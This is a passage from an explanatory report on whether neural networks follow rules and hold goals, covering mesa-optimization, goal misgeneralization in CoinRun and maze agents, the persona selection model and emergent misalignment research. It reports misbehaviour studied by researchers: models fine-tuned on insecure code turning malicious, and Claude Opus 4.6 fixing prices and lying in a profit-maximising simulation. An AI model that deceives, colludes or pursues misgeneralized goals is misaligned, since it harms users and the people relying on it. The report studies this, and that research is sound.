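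### A correct statement of the problem

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues propose that symbolic descriptions and internal mechanisms belong to different levels of explanation, following David Marr. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, but explaining how they do it requires studying feathers, muscles and bones. Similarly, a symbolic system such as grammar or arithmetic may correctly describe the problem that a mind or network has to solve, while the mechanism inside only approximates the solution.

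On this view, a model that subtracts using partial clues still approximates subtraction, which is why its clues are useful. Its training text contained correct subtractions, so training favored weights that tend to give the same answers as the rule. Griffiths and colleagues stress that today's networks show rule-like abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, including language, mathematics and computer code.

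This partly answers Antony and Levine, who thought that symbolic explanations were a fantasy if they described only inputs and outputs. The rule of subtraction can explain a network's answers through how training set its weights, even if nothing in the network carries out the rule. This claim is weaker than Smolensky's, because he wanted to derive how closely the rule holds from the units and weights, and the content of the training data doesn't determine that.

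Griffiths and colleagues describe several cases where the approximation fails. Small changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make a language model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. Common patterns in a model's training data can interfere with systematic reasoning. Researchers have found components that name the recipient of a gift, the task in the Juana and Kristi sentences, but these stop working after small changes in grammar. People also depart from the rules. Like language models, they are more likely to misjudge whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

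Griffiths and colleagues therefore think that networks may describe human thought more accurately than purely symbolic models do. They don't claim to have ruled out an exact symbol system inside a network, and they expect networks to fall somewhere between having one and having no symbols at all. In their view, researchers can no longer tell from behaviour alone whether a system uses symbols, because networks now do most of the things that once seemed to require them.

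### Reasoning in writing

Developers now train many language models to write intermediate steps before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input, so the model can use earlier steps to produce later ones. This resembles Smolensky's account of memorised rules, which a network retrieves as sentences and then carries out.

The parallel is close in some respects. A model writes its steps one at a time, and carrying out each one still depends on the weights, as Smolensky expected. For example, a model that writes out 226 − 68 column by column only has to find 16 − 8 = 8 and 11 − 6 = 5, then copy down the remaining 1. It might do each of these small subtractions with partial clues and still follow the school method overall.

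Writing also removes some kinds of error. Inside the network, small errors in activations can cause small errors in later ones. But when the model writes a word, it picks one from a fixed vocabulary, so small errors that don't change its choice don't appear in the text, just as small voltage errors disappear in a computer chip. An exact symbolic description therefore has a better chance of fitting a language model's written reasoning than any other part of the model.

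A wrong word stays in the text unless the model corrects it. If each step is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects its mistakes, it will complete 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, gives another reason to think that words help networks reason. He argues that the success of language models vindicates networks as a design, but also shows the value of natural language as a symbolic medium for thought. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million. Predicting text therefore involves far fewer possibilities than predicting video, and most of the details that text leaves out don't matter.

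Rothschild supports this by observing that, when he wrote, no network reasoned well across many subjects without extensive training on language. This is evidence that training on language helps, but not specifically that writing out steps does, since a language model that answers immediately has had the same training.

Language models also differ from Smolensky's account in the order of learning. In his account, the memorised rule comes first and practice trains the weights later. A language model acquires most of its trained weights first, by predicting text. Once those weights can produce an answer directly, the model may write out the steps of a rule without using them to reach the answer. A sentence that describes borrowing from the tens column is therefore, by itself, no better evidence of the model's method than the correct answer is. The swapping test applies here too. The model is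 using what it wrote if changing one number in the written steps changes the answer as the rule requires, whereas an unchanged answer means that something else produced it.

### What each view can claim

The edits to GPT-OSS are the hardest result for eliminativists to explain. Researchers moved an adjective from one noun to another and predicted the new output 98% of the time, which they could not have done if their description referred to nothing real. The eliminativist case is stronger for arithmetic in Llama, where the units that produce the answer do not borrow or carry. But this is evidence only against the claim that the model uses the school method internally. Assuming that the model subtracts still lets us predict its answers to problems it can do.

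The implementationalist view fits networks' representations of short lists and simple sentences well. In these cases, vectors computed from the equation can replace the network's own with little or no loss. These cases were easy because the researchers already knew which roles the task required. The view fits less well for varied sentences, some of the edits to GPT-OSS, and arithmetic. These errors don't refute it, because a better choice of roles might remove some of them, and a network might correct others before they affect its answers. Supporters of the view would have to find those roles or show where the correction happens.

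This leaves the limitivist view in the best position, though it doesn't yet meet Smolensky's own standard of showing where symbolic rules hold, how closely, and why. McCoy and colleagues measured how closely symbolic descriptions fit for many tasks and found some of the places where the fit is poor. They do not know why it is poor there, and they do not commit to a condition under which the descriptions would become exact, though they mention more training, a larger network, greater numerical precision and less noise as possibilities. Smolensky could prove what the conditions were for the circuit network. Researchers studying a language model can so far report how often a symbolic description failed in the cases they tried, but cannot derive from the weights when it will fail next.

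## Three views of what a learned goal is

Anyone who can subtract can see the mistake when a language model gets 226 − 68 wrong, but it is less clear what would count as a mistake in pursuing a goal. People say that a chess network is trying to win, or that an AI assistant wants to be helpful. Like rules, these goals describe a system made of weights in everyday concepts. If rules describe such a system only approximately, goals may too, but that depends on what a learned goal is.

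### Goals without desires

Smolensky required a cognitive system to satisfy many goal conditions, but he deliberately used "goal" to mean only a condition that the system tends to bring about or maintain, not something it has in mind. He thought the networks of his time had nothing that deserved to be called a psychology of beliefs and desires.

His example of a river that carries messages between well-chosen places shows that the fewer environments we consider, the more goals we can ascribe to a system. The same is true of trained networks. Any set of tests covers a limited range of situations, and the narrower that range is, the more goals fit the results.

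Smolensky gave special importance to the goal of prediction, which means working out missing information from partial information. One reason was that a system that can predict the effects of its actions can select actions that lead to particular effects. Such a system comes closer to having a goal in the ordinary sense, because something inside it has to determine which effects those are.

### An objective inside the network

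*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network might resemble the cap or the designer, and we can't tell which from its behaviour alone, because the definition concerns the algorithm the network runs.

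If a network does search, its internal objective is whatever training happened to produce, and it may differ from the developers' training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this internal objective a "mesa-objective". They imagine a network that learns to navigate mazes where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. It would earn the same reward in these mazes whether it searched for routes to doors or routes to red things. An observer can also infer an objective that any system's behaviour appears to serve, but this is often uninformative, since even a bottle cap perfectly serves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

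Why would training produce search and not just a large stock of good habits? Hubinger and colleagues think it depends on how varied the tasks are. They measure optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of possible policies, where a policy is a complete way of behaving. Suppose that training supplies *P* bits in total, and that it takes *f(x)* of them to build a network that can do *x* bits of searching whenever it faces a new situation. The remaining bits go into tuning habits, and have to be shared among *N* kinds of situation that each require different behaviour. Each situation then benefits from

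(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. The *x* is not divided by *N*, because the network can apply its whole search to whatever situation it is in. The table takes *P* as 1,000 and *f(x)* as *x*², both invented for illustration, and gives the amount of search that makes the total largest.

| Kinds of situation | Bits from tuned habits | Bits from search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 45 | 10 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 |

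As the number of kinds of situation grows, the share of the work done by search rather than habits rises from almost none to more than half. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model is crude. Its key assumption here is that every situation requires completely different behaviour. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature network, however, could learn 18 patterns with eight inputs because most of the patterns shared a regularity. When situations overlap in this way, tuning for one helps with the others, and search has less of an advantage.

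They also argue that training that favours compact solutions may favour search, since a procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of the turns through one long maze. A limit on computing time favours ready-made heuristics. In 2019 they expected most existing networks to be collections of tuned heuristics. They assumed that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, though they noted that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

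### A network that plans

Six years later, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of search in a network with no built-in planning procedure or separate model of its environment. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from 250 million moves, and it runs its three layers three times before each move.

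Each layer has 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues tested whether those numbers contain information about the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. In both cases the possible answers are the four directions and "never". To predict the answers, they used linear probes, which are classifiers that only take weighted sums. A probe with 160 weights can hardly plan a route, and probes that received the board instead of the network's numbers did far worse, so the network must have done most of the computation behind these predictions.

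When the decoded answers are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one example, the network began planning a short route that would not have worked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could steer the network's behaviour by altering the plans inside it. These plans emerged during training at the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

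This is strong evidence of planning but weaker evidence of an internal objective. The probes show where the network is going to push the boxes, but not whether it represents what makes one plan better than another, such as the number of boxes that end up on targets. A network that always extended paths backward from squares marked as targets might produce similar plans without representing its goal anywhere, since the goal would be implicit in the procedure. To find an internal objective, researchers would have to locate a state that determines what counts as success, change it, and see the same planning process push the boxes somewhere else.

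### A summary of many dispositions

A goal might instead be a summary of what a system tends to do in many contexts, and need not correspond to any one thing inside it. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The philosophical position behind this practice is interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could qualify, and that the view does not require a system to be conscious or intelligent.

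The best argument for this position is that people attribute goals to each other all the time, mostly successfully, without knowing anything about neurons. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that we ask questions because we want to know something and believe that the other person may know it. This explanation would be just as good if the brain worked quite differently from how we imagine. Such explanations also allow for exceptions. When someone who wants to lose weight eats cake, we don't conclude that they never had the goal.

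Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both a language model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. By that standard, accurately predicting a model's behavior from a supposed desire would be only part of the evidence that the model has that desire.

Shard theory, a proposal from AI alignment research, turns the idea of many dispositions into a claim about mechanism. According to the theory, reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward in the contexts where they were active. This produces many separate influences on decisions ("shards"), each active in only some contexts. A maze network might have one shard that moves it towards anything red in view, another that makes it follow walls when nothing red is in view, and a third that turns it back from dead ends. "It is trying to reach the door" would summarise all of them,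 much as "it subtracts" summarises the partial clues that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama.

Interpretationism and shard theory are easy to confuse, but only shard theory conflicts with the idea of an internal objective. An interpretationist can say that the maze network wants to reach the door, whether it searches for routes or relies on a bundle of habits, as long as saying so explains the network's behavior.

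### Putting a number on a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's idea to measure how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour. Given a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, the measure is how much better one can predict the system's actions by assuming that it pursues high utility than by guessing at random.

This requires a prediction of what a system with that utility function would do. MacDermott and colleagues do not assume that it acts perfectly. For each level of success, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. When there is a single decision, the probability of each action is then proportional to e^(βU), where *U* is the action's expected utility and β (beta) sets how reliably the system picks the better action. Smolensky's networks follow a law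 of the same form, with harmony in place of utility and 1/T in place of β. The score is

average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)]

with β set to whatever value makes the score highest.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally often. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the β that best predicts its behaviour is ln 2 (about 0.69), which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's choice is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum when there are two options.

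The same method can be applied to another mouse, which ignores the cheese and always goes left, and to another goal, being on the left.

| Mouse | Cheese on the left | Score for "reach the cheese" | Score for "be on the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 50% of trials | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always goes to the cheese | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
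| Always goes left | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the cheese is on the left in 90% of trials, a mouse that ignores it and always goes left gets a higher score for pursuing cheese than a mouse that responds to the cheese 80% of the time. When the cheese is on the left in every trial, going left and pursuing cheese both fit the first mouse's behavior perfectly. This is an example of Smolensky's trade-off, since restricting the environments has given the mouse an extra goal.

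MacDermott and colleagues found a related effect in a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal region from one square to as many as four and examined optimal policies for each size. The score for the actual goal fell as the region grew, because more behaviors would have reached it by luck. A narrower goal, made up of only the nearest squares in the region, predicted the agent's behavior better than the actual goal did.

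They also prove that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. For example, if a system can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it scores at least as high for goals about tomorrow as for goals about next week. The score alone therefore can't show which of the two the system ultimately aims for.

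*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also finds problems with looking for goals inside a network, since researchers would first have to decide what counts as a goal. The mice partly support this conclusion, because their scores depend on which outcomes and environments the observer chooses. But once the observer has stated those choices, anyone can check the score by arithmetic. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures only the evidence that the chosen variables provide. For example, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, so it would be pointless to measure how far a language model is directed at the text it writes.

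### Goals that belong to a character

A language model can write convincingly about what someone wants without wanting it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent David's goal of getting the job.

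Marks, Lindsey and Olah work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They propose that an AI assistant is also a character of this sort. A language model learns to portray many different people, fictional figures and machines as it learns to predict text. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes in conversations with users. On this account, the Assistant's goals largely explain what the system does, and it may be a mistake to attribute those goals to the network.

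The account explains some puzzling results of training. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code without telling the user, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if training shifted the models towards the kind of character who would sabotage someone's code. A stored objective about code or an isolated coding habit would not lead us to expect it. The same examples had no such effect when the user explicitly asked for insecure code, since writing it was then just complying with the request. Similarly, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to give the number of US states as 38, as a person in the nineteenth century might.

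Marks and colleagues cite evidence from a study of GPT-4o, which found an internal feature that strongly influences this broader misbehaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Training apparently drew on a representation that the model already used to portray people.

People disagree about how much of the system's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the model is like a simulation engine with no aims of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and might stop. Between these, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even though none of the characters has that aim. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, expresses confidence that the idea is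 an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete.

One experiment shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads would mean an easy probability question, and tails would mean a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it usually favoured the task that Claude prefers, whereas the model before further training was close to even. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected what the model wrote as the user. This might be a sign of aims in the network itself, or the training might only have spilled over from one character to another.

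The account can't cover every learned goal. The Sokoban network never learned to portray anyone, and Marks and colleagues point out that networks trained from scratch on chess and Go also learn goal-directed behavior. They think much more reinforcement learning could give language models aims that belong to no character. However, they did not notice the account becoming less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

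The persona account identifies which character has a goal, but it leaves open what that goal consists of. If a character called David wants a job, the model might hold a representation of his ambition and use it to choose what he does next. That representation would be something like an internal objective assigned to David. Alternatively, "David wants the job" might summarise many tendencies in how the model continues sentences about him.

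### From rules to goals

A network built from soft constraints follows rules only approximately. This gives less support than it might seem to for the claim that the network can have goals only approximately, because goals differ from rules in relevant ways.

Ohm's law holds whatever a network does, so Smolensky could count 28 of 30 runs as correct and prove when the errors would disappear. Goals have no such independent standard. If the maze network walks past a blue door to a red vase, it may have failed to reach a door or succeeded in reaching something red. The reward used in training doesn't settle which, because the network may have learned to pursue something other than what training selected for.

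Smolensky's account of meaning does not help identify the network's goal, because it takes the goal as given. He proposed that a system's internal states represent its environment correctly to the extent that the system meets its goal conditions, and only with respect to those goals. Whether the state that becomes active near the vase is a mistaken "door" or a correct "red thing" therefore depends on the goal. The contrast with rules is less sharp for language, since English grammar has no authority beyond its speakers either. Linguists can still tell slips from rules, partly because speakers correct themselves. A network that returned to its course after a disturbance would give similar evidence of its goal.

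Training also treats goals differently from rules. In the rule of 78 network, training compared every output unit with the right answer, and the rule emerged as a by-product. In reinforcement learning, the score may depend only on the outcome, such as whether the boxes are on the targets, regardless of how they got there. This is a reason to expect descriptions of a network's goals to be more accurate than descriptions of its methods, at least in situations like those it was trained on. It does not show that the network represents the goal internally, just as a bottle cap's usefulness does not show that the cap represents its purpose. It also applies less to the first stage of a language model's training, which rewards accurate prediction of the next word regardless of the text's effects.

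Finally, a network can store a goal explicitly even if all its processing is soft. Smolensky allowed for this with rules, which a network can memorise as sentences and then carry out. A goal may take only one sentence, and with a language model that sentence is often part of the input. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to run a business for maximum profit, and it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The profit goal came from the instructions, so its source can be identified without searching the weights.

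A goal can still be an approximate description if the concepts in it are approximate. A network that pursues the goal "reach the door" has to recognise doors, and its pattern for a door may vary with the surroundings, as the pattern for coffee differs between coffee in a cup and coffee in a can. Even if the network searches flawlessly for routes to whatever activates that pattern, there might be no definite answer to whether its goal includes a hatch, a curtain or a door painted on a wall.

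## Whether attributed goals hold in unusual situations

The imaginary network described earlier learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. In unfamiliar mazes, "it is trying to reach the door" may no longer predict what it does. It might wander and get stuck, go efficiently to a red vase and stop there, or go to doors in small mazes and to red things in large ones.

This report calls these failures breakdown, a wrong goal and switching. Breakdown is the only one in which the network's behavior becomes incoherent, as the circuit network's does when its temperature is too high. A network with the wrong goal is as competent as before, but the observer misdescribed it from the start, and the training mazes didn't reveal the mistake. In switching, two descriptions each hold in some circumstances, and the mistake is to apply one of them everywhere. One could also call "doors in small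 mazes, red things in large ones" a single complicated goal. By Dennett's criterion, that description is worth using if its conditions are short to state and predict new cases.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable agent can use its abilities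 to bring about very bad outcomes, whereas an incapable one only causes accidents.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. In a retest, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference is only 8% of the levels that the baseline missed, and it may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than any pursuit of the coin.

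Langosco and colleagues also propose a test to distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one whose behavior has broken down. The test compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which it was heading for some goal and one in which it was following a policy with no goal. They tried this on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square. The table gives the surprise of each explanation, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

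| Behaviour after the change | Surprise if it has a goal | Surprise if it has none | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The agent with the wrong goal counts as goal-directed just as clearly as the one that works properly. But the method needs a list of candidate goals. On the grid, the candidates were all the accessible squares. Langosco and colleagues concede that in larger environments a useful list is hard to define and the calculation soon becomes intractable.

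Even in CoinRun it was not obvious which goal the agents had learned, since "run to the right" and "reach the wall" fit the same behaviour. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, so "run to the right" was the better description of its actions. The training procedure also produces a critic, which guides the agent's training by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. The critic's estimates therefore favoured reaching the wall, even though the agent's actions fit "run to the right" better.

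An agent with an internal objective such as "get as far right as possible" would have behaved this way, but so would an agent with no objective, only habits of moving right and jumping over obstacles. The view that goals belong to a character does not apply here, because the agent never learned to portray anyone. CoinRun therefore shows that the obvious goal attribution was wrong, but not what the agent's goal consists of.

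Two of their other experiments are harder to classify. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a wrong goal only if the designers cared about shape, which the reward had never specified. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. We could predict even this by assuming that the agent wants keys, but someone who saw only the end of the game might think the agent had stopped working properly.

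### Cheese or corner

A maze network from the same research behaves less uniformly. In its training mazes, a piece of cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found that when the cheese can be anywhere, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square, and tried to predict the network's choice from three distances. These were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the split to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese.

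Always guessing "cheese" would have been right in 71.4% of mazes. Predictions based on the three distances were right in 82.4%, which removes somewhat more than a third of the errors. Straight-line distance made a difference even after accounting for the number of steps. It would not affect a planner that considered only the length of its route, so it seems that nearby cheese activates a tendency to approach it. This is switching, and a short list of conditions predicts a good part of it. The remaining errors might come from unidentified conditions or from something closer to breakdown.

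About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the activations change with the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from a run on another maze. This changed the most likely move at the parting square in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers often sent the network towards the matching part of the maze. But no edit worked as well as moving the real cheese, and the edits worked less well the further the target was from the route to the corner.

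This comes close to the test for an internal objective, in which researchers move the goal inside the network and see the behaviour follow. If the network's behaviour depended entirely on one such objective, moving it should have redirected the network completely. It did so only partly, which fits better with shard theory's view that separate influences shape behaviour. The evidence also doesn't establish that the network has any objective. A channel that tracks the cheese shows where the network registers cheese, but not that reaching it counts as success, since a network that had learned to avoid cheese would need such a channel too.

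### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The models trained on insecure code also became malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers and then asked it questions such as how to make money quickly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known rate of malicious answers, about 20%, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

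Fine-tuning can also simply damage a model, and a damaged model gives bad answers too. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, therefore measured the two effects separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception and discrimination, leaving out test items on the subject of the training data. The score is

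(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a model whose rate rises from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. They separately counted how many answers made sense. That share fell in every model, but not in step with the misbehaviour. Qwen3-8B lost the most, 26.5 percentage points, and had a moderate average score of 0.236, whereas Llama-3.3-70B lost 11.1 points and scored 0.306. The exception may be Ministral-3-14B, which had the highest score, 0.565, but also became worse at ordinary science, arithmetic and instruction-following tests. Breakdown could explain part of its result. In the other models, emergent misalignment looks more like a change of goal than a loss of coherence.

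Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that most strongly control the misbehaviour. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is the one Marks and colleagues cite, which is active on quotations from dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of answers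 misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

These results fit the character view better than an internal objective of writing flawed code. They do not fit an objective of harming people well either, since that should have appeared in far more than 6% or 20% of answers. If the model had instead picked up many tendencies from its training examples, the change should be strongest for prompts that resemble the examples and weaker for prompts that are less similar.

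Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested for such fading in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 prompts that people had written to chatbots and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the average training prompt. The farther a prompt was from the average training prompt, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 pairings of model and dataset. When they instructed an ordinary model to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona.

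That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The average of −0.08 covers four models whose correlations ran from −0.66 to +0.69, so distance mattered in some of them, but in opposite directions. The −0.73 is a correlation between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best result. And a character who appears only when the context resembles the training data would produce the same fading. Another of their results is harder to explain on the character view. Rewriting the training data in another format, for instance turning bad medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, although the content stayed the same.

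In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of switching. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry. The recipes had nothing to do with boredom or making money. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", an idea that combines the character view with the context-dependence that shard theory predicts.

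Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and both of those models had more than 200 billion weights. The effect usually appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of the skill at writing insecure code. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, which is much closer in subject to their test questions about harm, affected all 12 models, and stopping early never avoided the effect while preserving that much of the trained skill.

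Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed. The two newest models in their set changed the least, with average scores of 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's score may be an artefact, because the fine-tuning method could adjust the attention components in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception.

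### What models say they value and what they choose

People also attribute values to language models by asking the models what they value. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models and 55 people a standard questionnaire about ten basic human values, then compared their answers with the decisions they made in situations based on Reddit requests for advice. The correlation between the values they stated and the values reflected in their decisions was only 0.4 for people and 0.3 for models.

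The ten models' decisions correlated almost perfectly with one another, while those of different people ranged from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Ten systems behaving erratically would be unlikely to make the same choices, so breakdown doesn't explain the result. Either the questionnaire describes the models wrongly, or questionnaires and requests for advice elicit different values. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation, since the gap between stated values and actions in the six models it tested varied with the value, the culture and the topic.

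If a model had an internal objective that it could accurately report, we would expect its questionnaire answers to match its advice closely. We would not expect this from a collection of dispositions, because answering a questionnaire and giving advice are different activities. The character view fits either result. A consistent character would give matching answers and advice, but the models learned to portray characters from the writing of people, who are themselves hardly more consistent than the models.

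Models can depart from their stated values even when they reason before acting. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used 4,941 scenarios in which models state their values, reason about the case and then write a dialogue. The dialogues still departed from the stated values, and checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning. When a model mentions honesty in its reasoning, that is weak evidence that honesty will determine what it does next, just as a model's written account of borrowing from the tens column was weak evidence about how it subtracts.

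A more promising approach is to infer a model's values from its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) introduced LitmusValues, which uses a model's decisions in 3,000 dilemmas to infer how it ranks 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. Privacy generally ranked high and creativity low. The inferred values also helped to predict risky behaviour on a separate test, as a goal attribution should if it holds in new situations. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet expanded each of 1,040 short questions into ten dilemmas, and a language model then labelled the values behind each option. The method's weakness is that it relies on these labels, so a choice made for some other reason still counts towards the labelled value.

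### Values in conflict

When the given facts contradict each other, Smolensky's circuit network settles on the state that breaks as few laws as possible. If a model's values are soft constraints, they should behave similarly, and several weak values together should sometimes outweigh a strong one. A strict ranking, which works like a hard rule, would never allow that. The invented example below gives privacy a weight of 2, truthfulness 1.5 and care 1, and uses the circuit model's probability law with a temperature of 0.5.

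| Conflict | Strict ranking | Weighted values |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy against truthfulness | privacy | privacy, 73% |
| Privacy against care | privacy | privacy, 88% |
| Privacy against truthfulness and care together | privacy | truthfulness and care, 73% |

Only the last row distinguishes weighing values from ranking them, so an ordered list of values, such as LitmusValues produces, doesn't show which a model does. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* also found that models' priorities depend on whether a situation affects humans or other AI systems, so even the weights may not be fixed.

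A dilemma with two options excludes compromises that may exist in practice. For example, someone asked to reveal a secret for a good cause could reveal part of it or ask for permission first. In other cases no useful compromise exists. A maze-solving network that stopped halfway between the cheese and the corner would reach neither, so it does best to go all the way to one of them. Sudden changes of behaviour are therefore compatible with soft constraints.

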